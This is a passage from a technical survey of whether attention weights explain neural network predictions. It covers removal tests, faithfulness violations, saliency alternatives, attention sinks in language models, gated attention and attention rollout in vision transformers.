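| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the decision more often than removing a random one, so the weights carry some information. But the decision stayed the same in 86 to 91 percent of documents, which surprised Serrano and Smith because most of these documents have ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that the evidence is often repeated. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it.

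In an extreme example of such repetition from *Double Trouble* (2021), a classifier labelled "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" as positive, and deleting any one of the seven words left the label unchanged, with a confidence of 1.0. An unchanged decision is therefore weak evidence that the removed input was unimportant. Serrano and Smith also used a finer test, measuring how far the class probabilities moved. Even when the highest attention weight exceeded that of a randomly chosen input by 0.4, removing either input often had nearly the same effect.

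### Removing positions until the decision changes

To deal with repeated evidence, Serrano and Smith removed positions in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention with a random order and two gradient-based rankings. The first ranks positions by the derivative of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and the second multiplies this derivative by the weight.

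Because the classification layer is linear, the derivative depends on how strongly the content at a position favours the predicted class over the others. Ranking positions by gradient therefore uses only their content, ranking by attention uses only their weight, and ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight uses both.

Removing inputs in order of attention weight usually changed the decision sooner than removing them in random order, but ranking them by gradient worked much better. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking changed the decision with fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ranking by the product of attention and gradient often required slightly fewer removals still.

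The gradient ranking was less impressive when Serrano and Smith removed only its first choice. These are the percentages of IMDB reviews whose predicted rating changed after the removal of a single position:

| Network | Top by attention | Top by gradient | Top by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, recurrent encoder | 14.4 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| Hierarchical, convolutional encoder | 18.1 | 22.8 | 25.5 |
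| Hierarchical, no encoder | 41.4 | 37.9 | 52.1 |
| Flat, recurrent encoder | 14.6 | 11.0 | 18.5 |
| Flat, convolutional encoder | 17.5 | 17.0 | 27.2 |
| Flat, no encoder | 27.9 | 11.4 | 36.8 |

In 14 of the 24 models, removing the gradient's top-ranked position changed fewer decisions than removing attention's. Removing the product's top-ranked position changed more decisions than removing attention's in all 24. This is what we would expect from the formula for removing one word from the one-layer transformer, where the effect depends on both the weight and the content. The gradient's advantage must come from cases that need several removals, probably because attention can rank evidence against the predicted class as highly as evidence for it, and removing evidence against the class makes the decision firmer. The gradient ranks such positions last.

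Models without an encoder changed their decisions after far fewer removals than models with one, and in them attention did about as well as the gradient or better. With a recurrent encoder, the decision often stayed the same until most positions were removed, even in the flat networks, which attend over hundreds of words. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many hidden states. If so, even the best possible ranking would be a poor explanation, because nobody can take in hundreds of highlighted words at once.

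They do not treat the gradient rankings as correct. The proper standard would be the smallest set of positions whose removal changes the decision, but a document has too many sets to check. Their method suits classifiers better than translation systems or language models, where almost any removal might change the output.

### Scores with the wrong sign

Later removal tests on text mostly use two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues codified, according to Sarpong and Commey. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the highest-ranked words, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency value. Researchers still use both measures for language models, for example in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026). *Contribution Weights* (2026) similarly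 ranked tokens and found that raw attention predicted the effect of removing them less well than scores that also use the value vectors.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, objected that such measures can miss an error of direction. A map may highlight an input that strongly affects the prediction but counts against it. Their test takes the input $x^*$ with the largest score $w(x^*)$, ignoring the sign, and removes it. It then calculates the change in the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$:

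$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

If $\Delta C$ is positive, the input supported the prediction. An explanation counts as a violation if $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine methods on nine datasets and averaged the results over three ways of removing an input. The table shows the percentage of violations.

| Method | Recurrent and convolutional networks | Transformers |
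|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Attention | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Attention times length of the value vector | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Gradient times input | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Attention times its gradient | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Attention rollout | – | 43.4 |
| LRP, last layer | – | 46.1 |
| LRP times attention gradient, all layers | – | 26.5 |
| Attention times its gradient, all layers | – | 21.2 |

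Every method had some violations. In the recurrent and convolutional networks, attention and its variant with value lengths were clearly the worst. In the transformers, ordinary saliency methods were no better, and gradient times input did worse than random scores. Only the three methods that multiply by the gradient of the attention weights did much better than chance. The transformers answered questions about photographs, so the second column is weak evidence about transformers that classify documents. But when Liu and colleagues added layers to their text classifiers, violations rose for almost every method.

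The test is somewhat harsh on attention. Attention weights are never negative, so the test counts a violation whenever removing the top input raises the model's confidence. In those cases, a bright word would mislead readers who take it as the reason for the prediction, but not readers who take it only as a word that mattered.

Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that the missing sign, which they blame for attention's violations, is only part of the problem. On Yelp reviews, attention had 31 percent violations, and multiplying it by the gradient reduced this to 2 percent. Using only the gradient's sign gave 16 percent, and using only its size gave 15 percent. Scores based on size, like attention weights, cannot be negative, so the improvement to 15 percent must come from choosing a different top input.

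### The case for using saliency methods instead

Bastings and Filippova wanted researchers to stop repairing attention maps and use saliency methods. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Most papers that use attention as an explanation want to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, whether or not they state this goal.
2. The intended user is usually a model developer. Developers need a faithful explanation in order to understand and improve the model, and plausibility matters less to them because the model may not follow human intuition.
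3. Saliency methods address this goal directly. They score each input word by its relevance to a chosen output, and they usually take account of the whole computation between the two.
4. Attention weights describe one point in that computation, where the representations may already mix information from several words.
5. Attention's convenience does not make up for this, because a gradient is nearly as easy to obtain.

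They conclude that, for this goal and this user, nobody can make a case for preferring attention.

Bastings and Filippova accept exceptions to the conclusion where the first two premises do not hold. Researchers may want to understand attention itself, for example to find out what different heads do, and other users may have other goals. Bastings and Filippova cite an experiment by Strout and colleagues in which people completed a task faster with attention maps trained on human annotations than with random or ordinary ones.

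The third premise is the most open to doubt, because a method designed for a goal may still fail to reach it. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular saliency method, and they admit that some are unreliable or break reasonable rules. More fundamentally, they argue that a list of scores, one per word, explains a prediction only in a very narrow sense and can't fully account for a deep nonlinear model. They mention methods that score pairs of words, and models that first select a few words and then predict from those alone. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) adds that saliency methods can favour certain words or positions for reasons unrelated to the model's evidence.

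Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared methods for finding the words that mattered to a BERT classifier, allowing each method about 1,000 passes through the model. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 82 points and integrated gradients only 34. A random search, which tried random sets of words and kept the best, scored 87. Random search has an advantage because it optimizes the measure that the experiment uses. Still, the results make it hard to treat saliency methods as one reliable alternative to attention.

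### Texts with holes

As with occlusion, the probability in all these tests may drop only because an incomplete text is unlike the training data. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary classifier that judges every normal sentence correctly but gives the opposite answer when there is no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" would reverse the classifier's answer, so "was" would look like the reason for the original prediction.

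Hase and colleagues think that this common version of the objection needs a stronger foundation. For a particular trained model, they argue, the experimenter clearly caused the drop by changing the input. Their own objection is that the drop may not reflect what the model learned from its data, which is what people expect an explanation to show. Suppose that someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a special mask token. The classifier never saw a mask token during this training, so its output for one depends largely on accidents such as its random starting parameters. Every explanation would compare the output for the word with that arbitrary output.

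Serrano and Smith's method partly avoids the problem because the encoder always processes the complete text. But after many removals, the document vector may be an average unlike any the classification layer received in training.

One way to avoid giving the classifier unfamiliar text is to replace the removed words with likely ones. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) averages the prediction over such replacements, on the grounds that any fixed filler, including a mask token, is unfamiliar to the classifier. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random words and instead recommended using mask tokens or blocking attention to the missing words, which reduced accuracy least. Filling in likely words often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more. They treated lost accuracy as a sign of unfamiliarity, which may be unfair to this method, because a fluent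 replacement can also change what the text means.

Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the inputs from the training data too and training a new model. Hase and colleagues object that this method can't evaluate the explanation of a single prediction by an existing model. They instead train the model from the start on both complete texts and copies with 50 to 95 percent of the words missing. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points.

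Training on incomplete texts also changed the explanations' scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 to 36 points. Hase and colleagues take such falls as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had distorted the original scores. However, the scores may also have fallen because a model trained on incomplete texts relies less on any particular words. The remedy also requires control over training, so it cannot correct a removal test on a model that somebody else has already trained.

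A simpler reply is to remove whole sentences. Rychener and colleagues took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and compared BERT's representations before and after removing text. Removing a random sentence shifted the distribution of representations by a distance of 4.1, compared with 8.6 for removing the same number of scattered words. For most of the language models they tried, a classifier could barely distinguish passages with a missing sentence from complete ones.

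### A removal test for legal predictions

Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, used attention over sentences to explain predictions of which laws apply to a legal case. They acknowledge Jain and Wallace's criticism but side with Wiegreffe and Pinter, arguing that attention provides at least partial transparency.

The model converts each sentence of the case description into a vector separately. Each statute has its own three attention heads, whose queries come from the statute's text. The heads take weighted averages of the sentence vectors, and a small network uses these averages to predict whether the statute applies. The explanation is the sentence with the highest weight in each head, so it has at most three sentences. For the section of the Indian Penal Code on cruelty to a wife, one explanation was a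 sentence about a man who harassed his wife over her dowry.

This design avoids two weaknesses of earlier attention maps, because each sentence vector contains no information from other sentences and each statute has its own map. Removing a sentence from the case has the same effect as setting its weights to zero and rescaling the rest, at least for cases within the model's limit of 150 sentences. Serrano and Smith's low bar is therefore equivalent to the higher one here, for claims about sentences but not words. The weights still have no sign, so a highlighted sentence could count against applying the statute.

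To check the explanations, Pawar and colleagues removed the highlighted sentences and counted how often the model stopped predicting the statute. They then kept only those sentences and counted how often the model still predicted it.

| Dataset | Prediction lost without the highlighted sentences | Prediction kept with only those sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Indian court cases, 100 possible statutes | 43.0% | 70.9% |
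| European Court of Human Rights, 10 possible articles | 12.2% | 90.2% |

They consider the explanations good. They attribute the low first figure for the European cases to long, repetitive descriptions, which is plausible because the cases average 72 sentences each.

The second column is harder to interpret because Pawar and colleagues report no results for randomly chosen sentences. There are only ten possible articles, and some are much more common than others, so the model might predict a common one from almost any few sentences. Keeping only the highlighted sentences would also hardly change the averages if those sentences already had most of the weight, whatever the other sentences contained. They also did not compare attention with a gradient ranking, so their test does not show whether another method would have found sentences that mattered more.

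## Deep language models that attend to tokens with little content

In Pawar and colleagues' statute model, a high attention weight refers to one identifiable sentence. But large language models apply attention again in every layer, which makes their attention maps harder to interpret in two ways. A position in a middle layer no longer stands for a single word, and much of the attention goes to tokens that contribute almost nothing, such as punctuation marks or the first token of the text.

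### How much of a word remains at its position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how thoroughly BERT mixes its input. They used the base version, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For the hidden state $\mathbf{e}_j^l$ at position $j$ in layer $l$, they calculated the gradient with respect to the embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$ of each input token. They then divided the length of each gradient by the total for all tokens:

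$$c_{i,j}^{l} = \frac{\lVert \partial \mathbf{e}_j^l/\partial \mathbf{x}_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial \mathbf{e}_j^l/\partial \mathbf{x}_k \rVert}$$

When $i = j$, this is the share of the position's original token. On 408 texts averaging 58 tokens, the median share was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. In the first three layers, the original token always had the largest share. By the sixth layer, another token had a larger share at 18 percent of positions, and in the last two layers at 30 percent.

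An equal split among 58 tokens would give each less than 2 percent, so a position still depends on its own token far more than on a typical neighbour. The shares come from plain gradient magnitudes, so they measure sensitivity rather than contribution.

Despite the mixing, Brunner and colleagues could usually tell which token a hidden state had started from. They trained a linear map to turn hidden states back into input embeddings, and it identified the right token within the sentence for 93 percent of last-layer states. So if an attention map for the tenth layer highlights the position labeled "dog", the label is usually right, but the attention may be transferring information about other words that earlier layers collected there.

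### Different weights with the same output

A transformer head is harder to manipulate than the recurrent classifiers of 2019 because it outputs a vector instead of one number. But Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give the same output if the text is long enough.

For one receiving position, the head's output is $\boldsymbol\alpha T$, where $\boldsymbol\alpha$ is a row of $n$ attention weights and $T$ is a matrix with one row for each token. Each row of $T$ is a transformed value vector. If value vectors have $d_v$ entries, the rows of $T$ span at most $d_v$ dimensions. With more than $d_v$ tokens, some rows must be combinations of others, so there are nonzero vectors $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ for which $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}T = 0$, and

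$$(\boldsymbol\alpha + \tilde{\mathbf{a}})\,T = \boldsymbol\alpha T$$

The new weights must also add up to 1, so the entries of $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ must add up to 0. This leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions in which the weights can vary. The weights must also be nonnegative. Softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so alternative weights exist for every text of 66 tokens or more. With 128 tokens, there are at least 63 directions for each head and receiving position.

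In a small example, three tokens have single-number values of 0, 1 and 2. Attention weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token has the highest weight in the first map and the lowest in the second.

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative weights and allowed the prediction to change slightly. In this proof, the alternative weights leave the head's output exactly the same, so the rest of the network's computation is unchanged too. Brunner and colleagues therefore proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. Effective and ordinary attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and become less correlated as texts get longer. Effective weights can be negative, which makes them harder to interpret as shares of attention.

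*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how the head generates its weights. The head computes them from queries and keys, so the size of the key vectors also affects how far the output determines the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly complained that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network. The way a trained head computes its weights limits which alternative maps it could produce, but in a long text, part of an attention map may still have no influence on anything the network does next.

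### BERT's separator token

BERT's input begins with a class token, and a separator token follows each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) extracted the attention maps of all 144 heads for 1,000 Wikipedia segments, each containing two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to the two separators. If attention had been spread evenly across tokens, the separators would have received about one sixty-fourth. Early heads often attended to the class token instead, and deep heads to full stops and commas.

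The separators might have been collecting a summary of each passage for other positions to use. Clark and colleagues doubted this because a separator would then have to attend broadly to its passage, whereas more than 90 percent of separators' attention went to themselves and each other.

Clark and colleagues proposed instead that when a head's function does not apply to a word, attention to a separator works as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In one head of the eighth layer, for example, the word that a direct object attends to most is its verb 86.8 percent of the time. Words other than nouns, to which this function does not apply, mostly attend to a separator.

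To test this idea, they calculated the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. Attention to separators became high at layer 5, and the gradients for that attention became very small from the same layer onwards. Slightly more or less attention to a separator therefore made almost no difference to BERT's predictions.

### Measuring the weighted value instead of the weight

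The gradients did not explain how a head could put most of its weight on a token and take so little from it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the explanation in the value vectors. They wrote the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$\mathbf{y}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(\mathbf{x}_j), \qquad f(\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{x}W^V + \mathbf{b}^V)\,W^O$$

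Here $f(\mathbf{x}_j)$ is the value vector at position $j$, transformed by the head's output matrix $W^O$. They measured the norm, or length, of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(\mathbf{x}_j)\rVert$, instead of the weight $\alpha_{i,j}$. This extends the one-layer network's "weight times value" to whole vectors, but the norm drops the sign.

They applied this measure to Wikipedia data from Clark and colleagues. Separators, class tokens and punctuation had large attention weights but generally small weighted vectors. For separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of $f(\mathbf{x})$ was −0.69, so the vector tended to be shorter where the weight was higher. The correlation was −0.34 for class tokens, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

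The value vectors also reduced the contribution of common words, which an attention map doesn't show. The rarer a word was in BERT's training data, the longer its transformed vector tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75), while its average attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues then studied word alignment in translation, training German-to-English transformers from five random seeds. Ding and colleagues had found attention much less accurate than smoothed saliency on this task, but they had matched the attention at each step to the word being predicted. A translation transformer receives the word it has just produced and predicts the next one, so the attention could correspond to either word. The table gives alignment error rates for both choices, in percent.

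| Map | Matched to the predicted word | Matched to the word just received |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, average over layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Attention weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norms, average over layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Norms, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |

The lowest error rate, 25.0 percent, is below the 36.4 percent for Ding and colleagues' smoothed saliency and the 28.4 percent for the alignment program fast-align. But value vectors account for only part of the improvement. In the best layer, matching the attention to the other word lowered the error rate of plain weights by 18 points, and switching from weights to norms lowered it by another 5.

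A researcher without human alignments might not find the right layer. When Kobayashi and colleagues matched attention to the word just received, the layer with the largest average norm was the best. When they matched attention to the predicted word, the layer chosen by the same rule had an error rate of 83.0 percent.

A vector's norm is also an incomplete measure of its contribution. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel each other, and later layers may not use a long vector's direction. In Liu and colleagues' tests on transformers, accounting for the value vector's length hardly reduced errors about the direction of a token's effect.

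### Attention sinks in models that generate text

Language models such as Meta's Llama family write text one token at a time, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted such models to run indefinitely in long conversations. Storing only the most recent keys and values saves memory, but the models broke down as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of storage.

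The table shows the effect on Llama-2-13B for a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Tokens in storage | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks instead of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

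Line breaks worked almost as well as the book's original opening words, which suggests that the model needed tokens in the first positions but that their content hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues named these initial tokens attention sinks. Removing them harmed some models less than others. Falcon-7B's perplexity, for example, rose only from 12.1 to 17.9.

The first token's share of attention can be very large. In Llama-2-7B, the last token of a 4,096-token text often gave it more than half of its attention in every layer except the bottom two. In a typical prompt to the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80 percent of the attention went to the special token that marks the start of the text, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

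Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to the softmax function. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is useful, so the head has to put the surplus weight on some token. Every later position can attend to the first token, so it is the easiest token for training to turn into a sink. To support this explanation, they trained a small model with an extra learnable token at the start of every text. Keeping this one token in storage was enough for stable predictions, whereas an ordinary model needed several.

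They also tried a softmax with 1 added to the denominator, which lets the attention weights add up to less than 1. This model still depended on its initial tokens, so the rule that weights must add up to 1 may not fully explain that dependence.

Attention sinks, like BERT's separators, have short value vectors. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. These keys still produce high attention scores because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

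Barbero and colleagues describe an attention head in Google's Gemma 7B that illustrates the result. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head changes the hidden state substantially when it attends to the apostrophe and hardly at all when it attends to the start token.

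### Why training produces sinks

Softmax explains why a head needs a place for surplus attention, but not why so many heads are idle so often. Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads are useful because they limit how much the model mixes its hidden states. Every attention layer mixes these states, and after many layers they could become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink adds little to the mixture. The researchers changed one word of a text given to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed the start token.

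Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they report evidence for both. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, obtained results that fit the second prediction poorly. They trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models, changing one design choice at a time. In their standard model, the sink ratio, a measure of how widespread sinks are among the heads, was 46.0 percent. It was nearly the same whether the maximum length of training texts was 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. But when they trained the model only on predictions made after the first 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, the ratio fell to between 1.2 and 13.0 percent. They infer that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

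Researchers also disagree about the role of "massive activations", a few entries in the first token's hidden state that become very large. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B the hidden state suddenly grows around layer 2, where the sink appears, and calls this growth a critical precursor. Sun and colleagues tested the connection. When they added a normalization step to each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio stayed at 44.7 percent. Another design reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised the ratio to 61.0 percent. Massive activations may help sinks form in ordinary models, but sinks can form without them.

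*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that sinks also form at the first position in models that have no special start token. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right, the sink moves around and often falls on white space or a mask token. Ignoring the first position is therefore not enough to avoid sinks when reading attention maps.

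### Gates that replace sinks

If a sink is a way of switching a head off, a head with a proper switch should not need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added such a switch by multiplying each head's output $Y$ by a gate:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

$X$ contains the hidden states of the receiving positions, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps every gate value between 0 and 1. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and in layer 21 from 83 to 4 percent. Perplexity also improved, from 6.03 to 5.76. A gate with the same values for every input left 36.4 percent of the attention on the first token.

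Sun and colleagues confirmed the effect in their own models, where a similar gate reduced the sink ratio from 46.0 to 4.5 percent without harming predictions. These experiments support the no-op explanation more strongly than the small gradients in BERT do, because they changed the supposed cause of sinks and the sinks largely disappeared.

The attention maps of a gated model look more informative, but they don't show the gate, just as Xu and colleagues' captioning maps left out a gate on the image. The average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' model was only 0.116, so a map could highlight two meaningful words while the gate discards nearly everything the head took from them. In an ordinary model, heavy attention to the first token is at least a clue that the head is idle.

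### Tokens that only seem empty

A token with no meaning can still matter to the prediction. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that attention sinks have been interpreted either as empty positions or as places where the model stores information for later. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that process both images and text, likewise cites an argument that the sink holds global information that shapes the output.

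In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) show another way that attention to an empty token can matter. They trained a film-review classifier that computed its attention query from the whole text but could attend only to the first five words and to four added tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D". These four were the same in every review. In one version, the classifier gave 68.0 percent of its attention to "A" on positive reviews, while on negative reviews it gave 93.5 percent to the four added tokens, almost all of it to "B", "C" and "D".

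The classifier had in effect determined its prediction when it computed the weights, and its later layers could recover that prediction from which letter it attended to. Measuring the weighted value would not correct this map, because "A" does contribute to the sum, even though the evidence for the prediction came from other words, which affected the weights through the query. Bai and colleagues built their classifier to make this shortcut easy, so the experiment shows that the shortcut is possible but doesn't show that it is common in large language models.

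A direct test of whether a head is idle is to set its output to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier study by Guo and colleagues, who did this with three heads of Llama-2-7B. The effect could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or the code-sharing site GitHub, so a head that is idle on one kind of text may be active on another. The 2025 paper proposes zeroing all the supposedly idle heads at once, and identifies them by their value vectors and outputs as well as their attention weights.

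### What gradients and removal tests show about a sink

Saliency methods do not all treat a sink in the same way. Suppose that a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a sink with a projected value of 0, and weights of 0.06 and 0.04 to two words with projected values of 2 and −1. Its output is 0.08. The formulas for the one-layer transformer then give these scores:

| Token | Attention weight | Weight times value | Derivative with respect to the raw attention score | Effect of removal |
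|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | 0 | −0.072 | −0.72 |
| First word | 0.06 | +0.12 | +0.115 | +0.123 |
| Second word | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.043 | −0.045 |

Weight times value ranks the sink last, the derivative ranks it second, and removal ranks it first by a wide margin. Removing the sink multiplies the other two weights by ten, so the output rises from 0.08 to 0.8. Leaving the sink out of a heatmap and rescaling the other weights creates a similar distortion, because the two words would then appear with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, as if the head had relied on them heavily.

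Llama 2's breakdown is a real example of this removal effect. A test like Serrano and Smith's, which sets a weight to zero and rescales the rest, could therefore rank the first token as the most important in the text. The network does need that position, but the ranking would be misleading about the importance of the word there. The same effect may explain why shuffling BERT's attention weights hurt its accuracy so much in Vashishth and colleagues' experiment, since shuffling moves weight from separators to tokens with longer value vectors.

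Replacing the word while keeping its position avoids the problem, as Xiao and colleagues did with line breaks. Deleting the word and running the model again may also work, because the next token then becomes the first. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues examined, over 98 percent of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. But the result depends on the model. When Barbero and colleagues removed Gemma 7B's start token, attention spread much more evenly, so the next token had not fully taken over its role.

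What a gradient shows depends on the variable the researcher differentiates with respect to. Clark and colleagues differentiated with respect to the attention weights and correctly found that separators had little effect. The gradient with respect to a value vector would not show this because, as in the one-layer transformer, it gives only the attention weight. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that it therefore also ignores the vector's length.

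Most saliency maps use the gradient with respect to the word's embedding. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this gradient should be small for a sink, because in the middle layers normalization turns the hidden states of different sink tokens into almost the same vector. Changing the word therefore hardly changes what later heads receive from it. This is an inference from the model's internal workings, not a test of saliency maps. A small gradient also would not measure the effect of removing the position, which in the example is ten times the derivative's estimate.

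## Vision transformers and methods that combine attention with gradients

Transformer-based image classifiers mix information from layer to layer, as language models do, but their attention maps can still look like a cut-out of the object in the photograph. This has encouraged researchers to repair attention maps rather than abandon them, and most of the repairs borrow from saliency methods.

### The class token's map

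A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches, which serve as its tokens. At the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels, patches 16 pixels wide form a 14-by-14 grid. Adding the class token brings the total to 197 tokens. Each head in each layer gives the class token a row of 197 attention weights. To draw an attention map, people drop the class token's weight on itself, arrange the other 196 weights in a grid, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

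The best-known maps of this kind come from DINO, a method for training without labels that Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) presented in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. Two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, receive different random crops of the same image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student must predict from a small part of the image what the teacher computes from most of it.

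The network was trained without labels for what the objects were or where they were. Yet in the last layer, the class token's attention followed the objects' outlines, and different heads attended to different things, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes. To measure how closely attention matched the objects, Caron and colleagues kept the patches with the most attention, up to 60 percent of the map's total, and compared them with the true outlines of objects in a standard set of photographs. The score is the area where the two shapes overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

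| Patch width | Random baseline | Network trained with labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| 8 pixels | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

### Outlining an object is not explaining a prediction

The DINO maps cannot explain why a network predicted a particular class, because DINO does not predict classes. Researchers can train a linear classifier on top of the finished network, but the attention map stays the same whatever that classifier predicts.

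The network trained with labels classified slightly better than DINO with a linear classifier (79.8 versus 77.0 percent of ImageNet photographs correct), but its last-layer map was hardly better than the random baseline. Either its class token had already collected the necessary information in earlier layers, or it relied on patches outside the object. The overlap score does not distinguish between these possibilities. *Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the measurement at every layer and found some support for the first. In networks trained with labels or captions, the late maps were much worse than in self-supervised networks, but the early and middle maps were more comparable.

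Comparing maps with object outlines has the same weakness as comparing them with word alignments in translation, because both tests give higher scores to maps that agree with people. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow around them, a faithful map should highlight the snow and would therefore score badly. Outlines are a reasonable standard for locating objects, but that task doesn't require attention weights. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) describes several later methods that locate objects by comparing patches with one another, usually through their key vectors.

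### Attention rollout

A last-layer map has a more basic problem, which is that the "patch" receiving attention is by then a mixture of many patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. The first, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that one position takes from another. It averages the weights over the heads of a layer, allows for the residual connection by mixing in the identity matrix $I$, and multiplies the layers together:

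$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Here $W_l$ is the averaged attention matrix of layer $l$, with one row for each receiving position. The map is the class token's row of the product.

Take a network with two layers, a class token and two patches. In the first layer, the class token and patch 1 attend only to themselves, while patch 2 gives 0.8 of its attention to patch 1 and 0.2 to itself. In the second layer, the class token gives 0.2 to patch 1 and 0.8 to patch 2. An attention map of the second layer would therefore show patch 2 as four times as bright as patch 1. With the tokens in the order class token, patch 1, patch 2, rollout gives

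$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.1 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.26&0.24\end{pmatrix}$$

Patch 1 now scores slightly higher. It gets 0.1 directly and 0.16 through position 2, because 40 percent of the information at position 2 came from patch 1.

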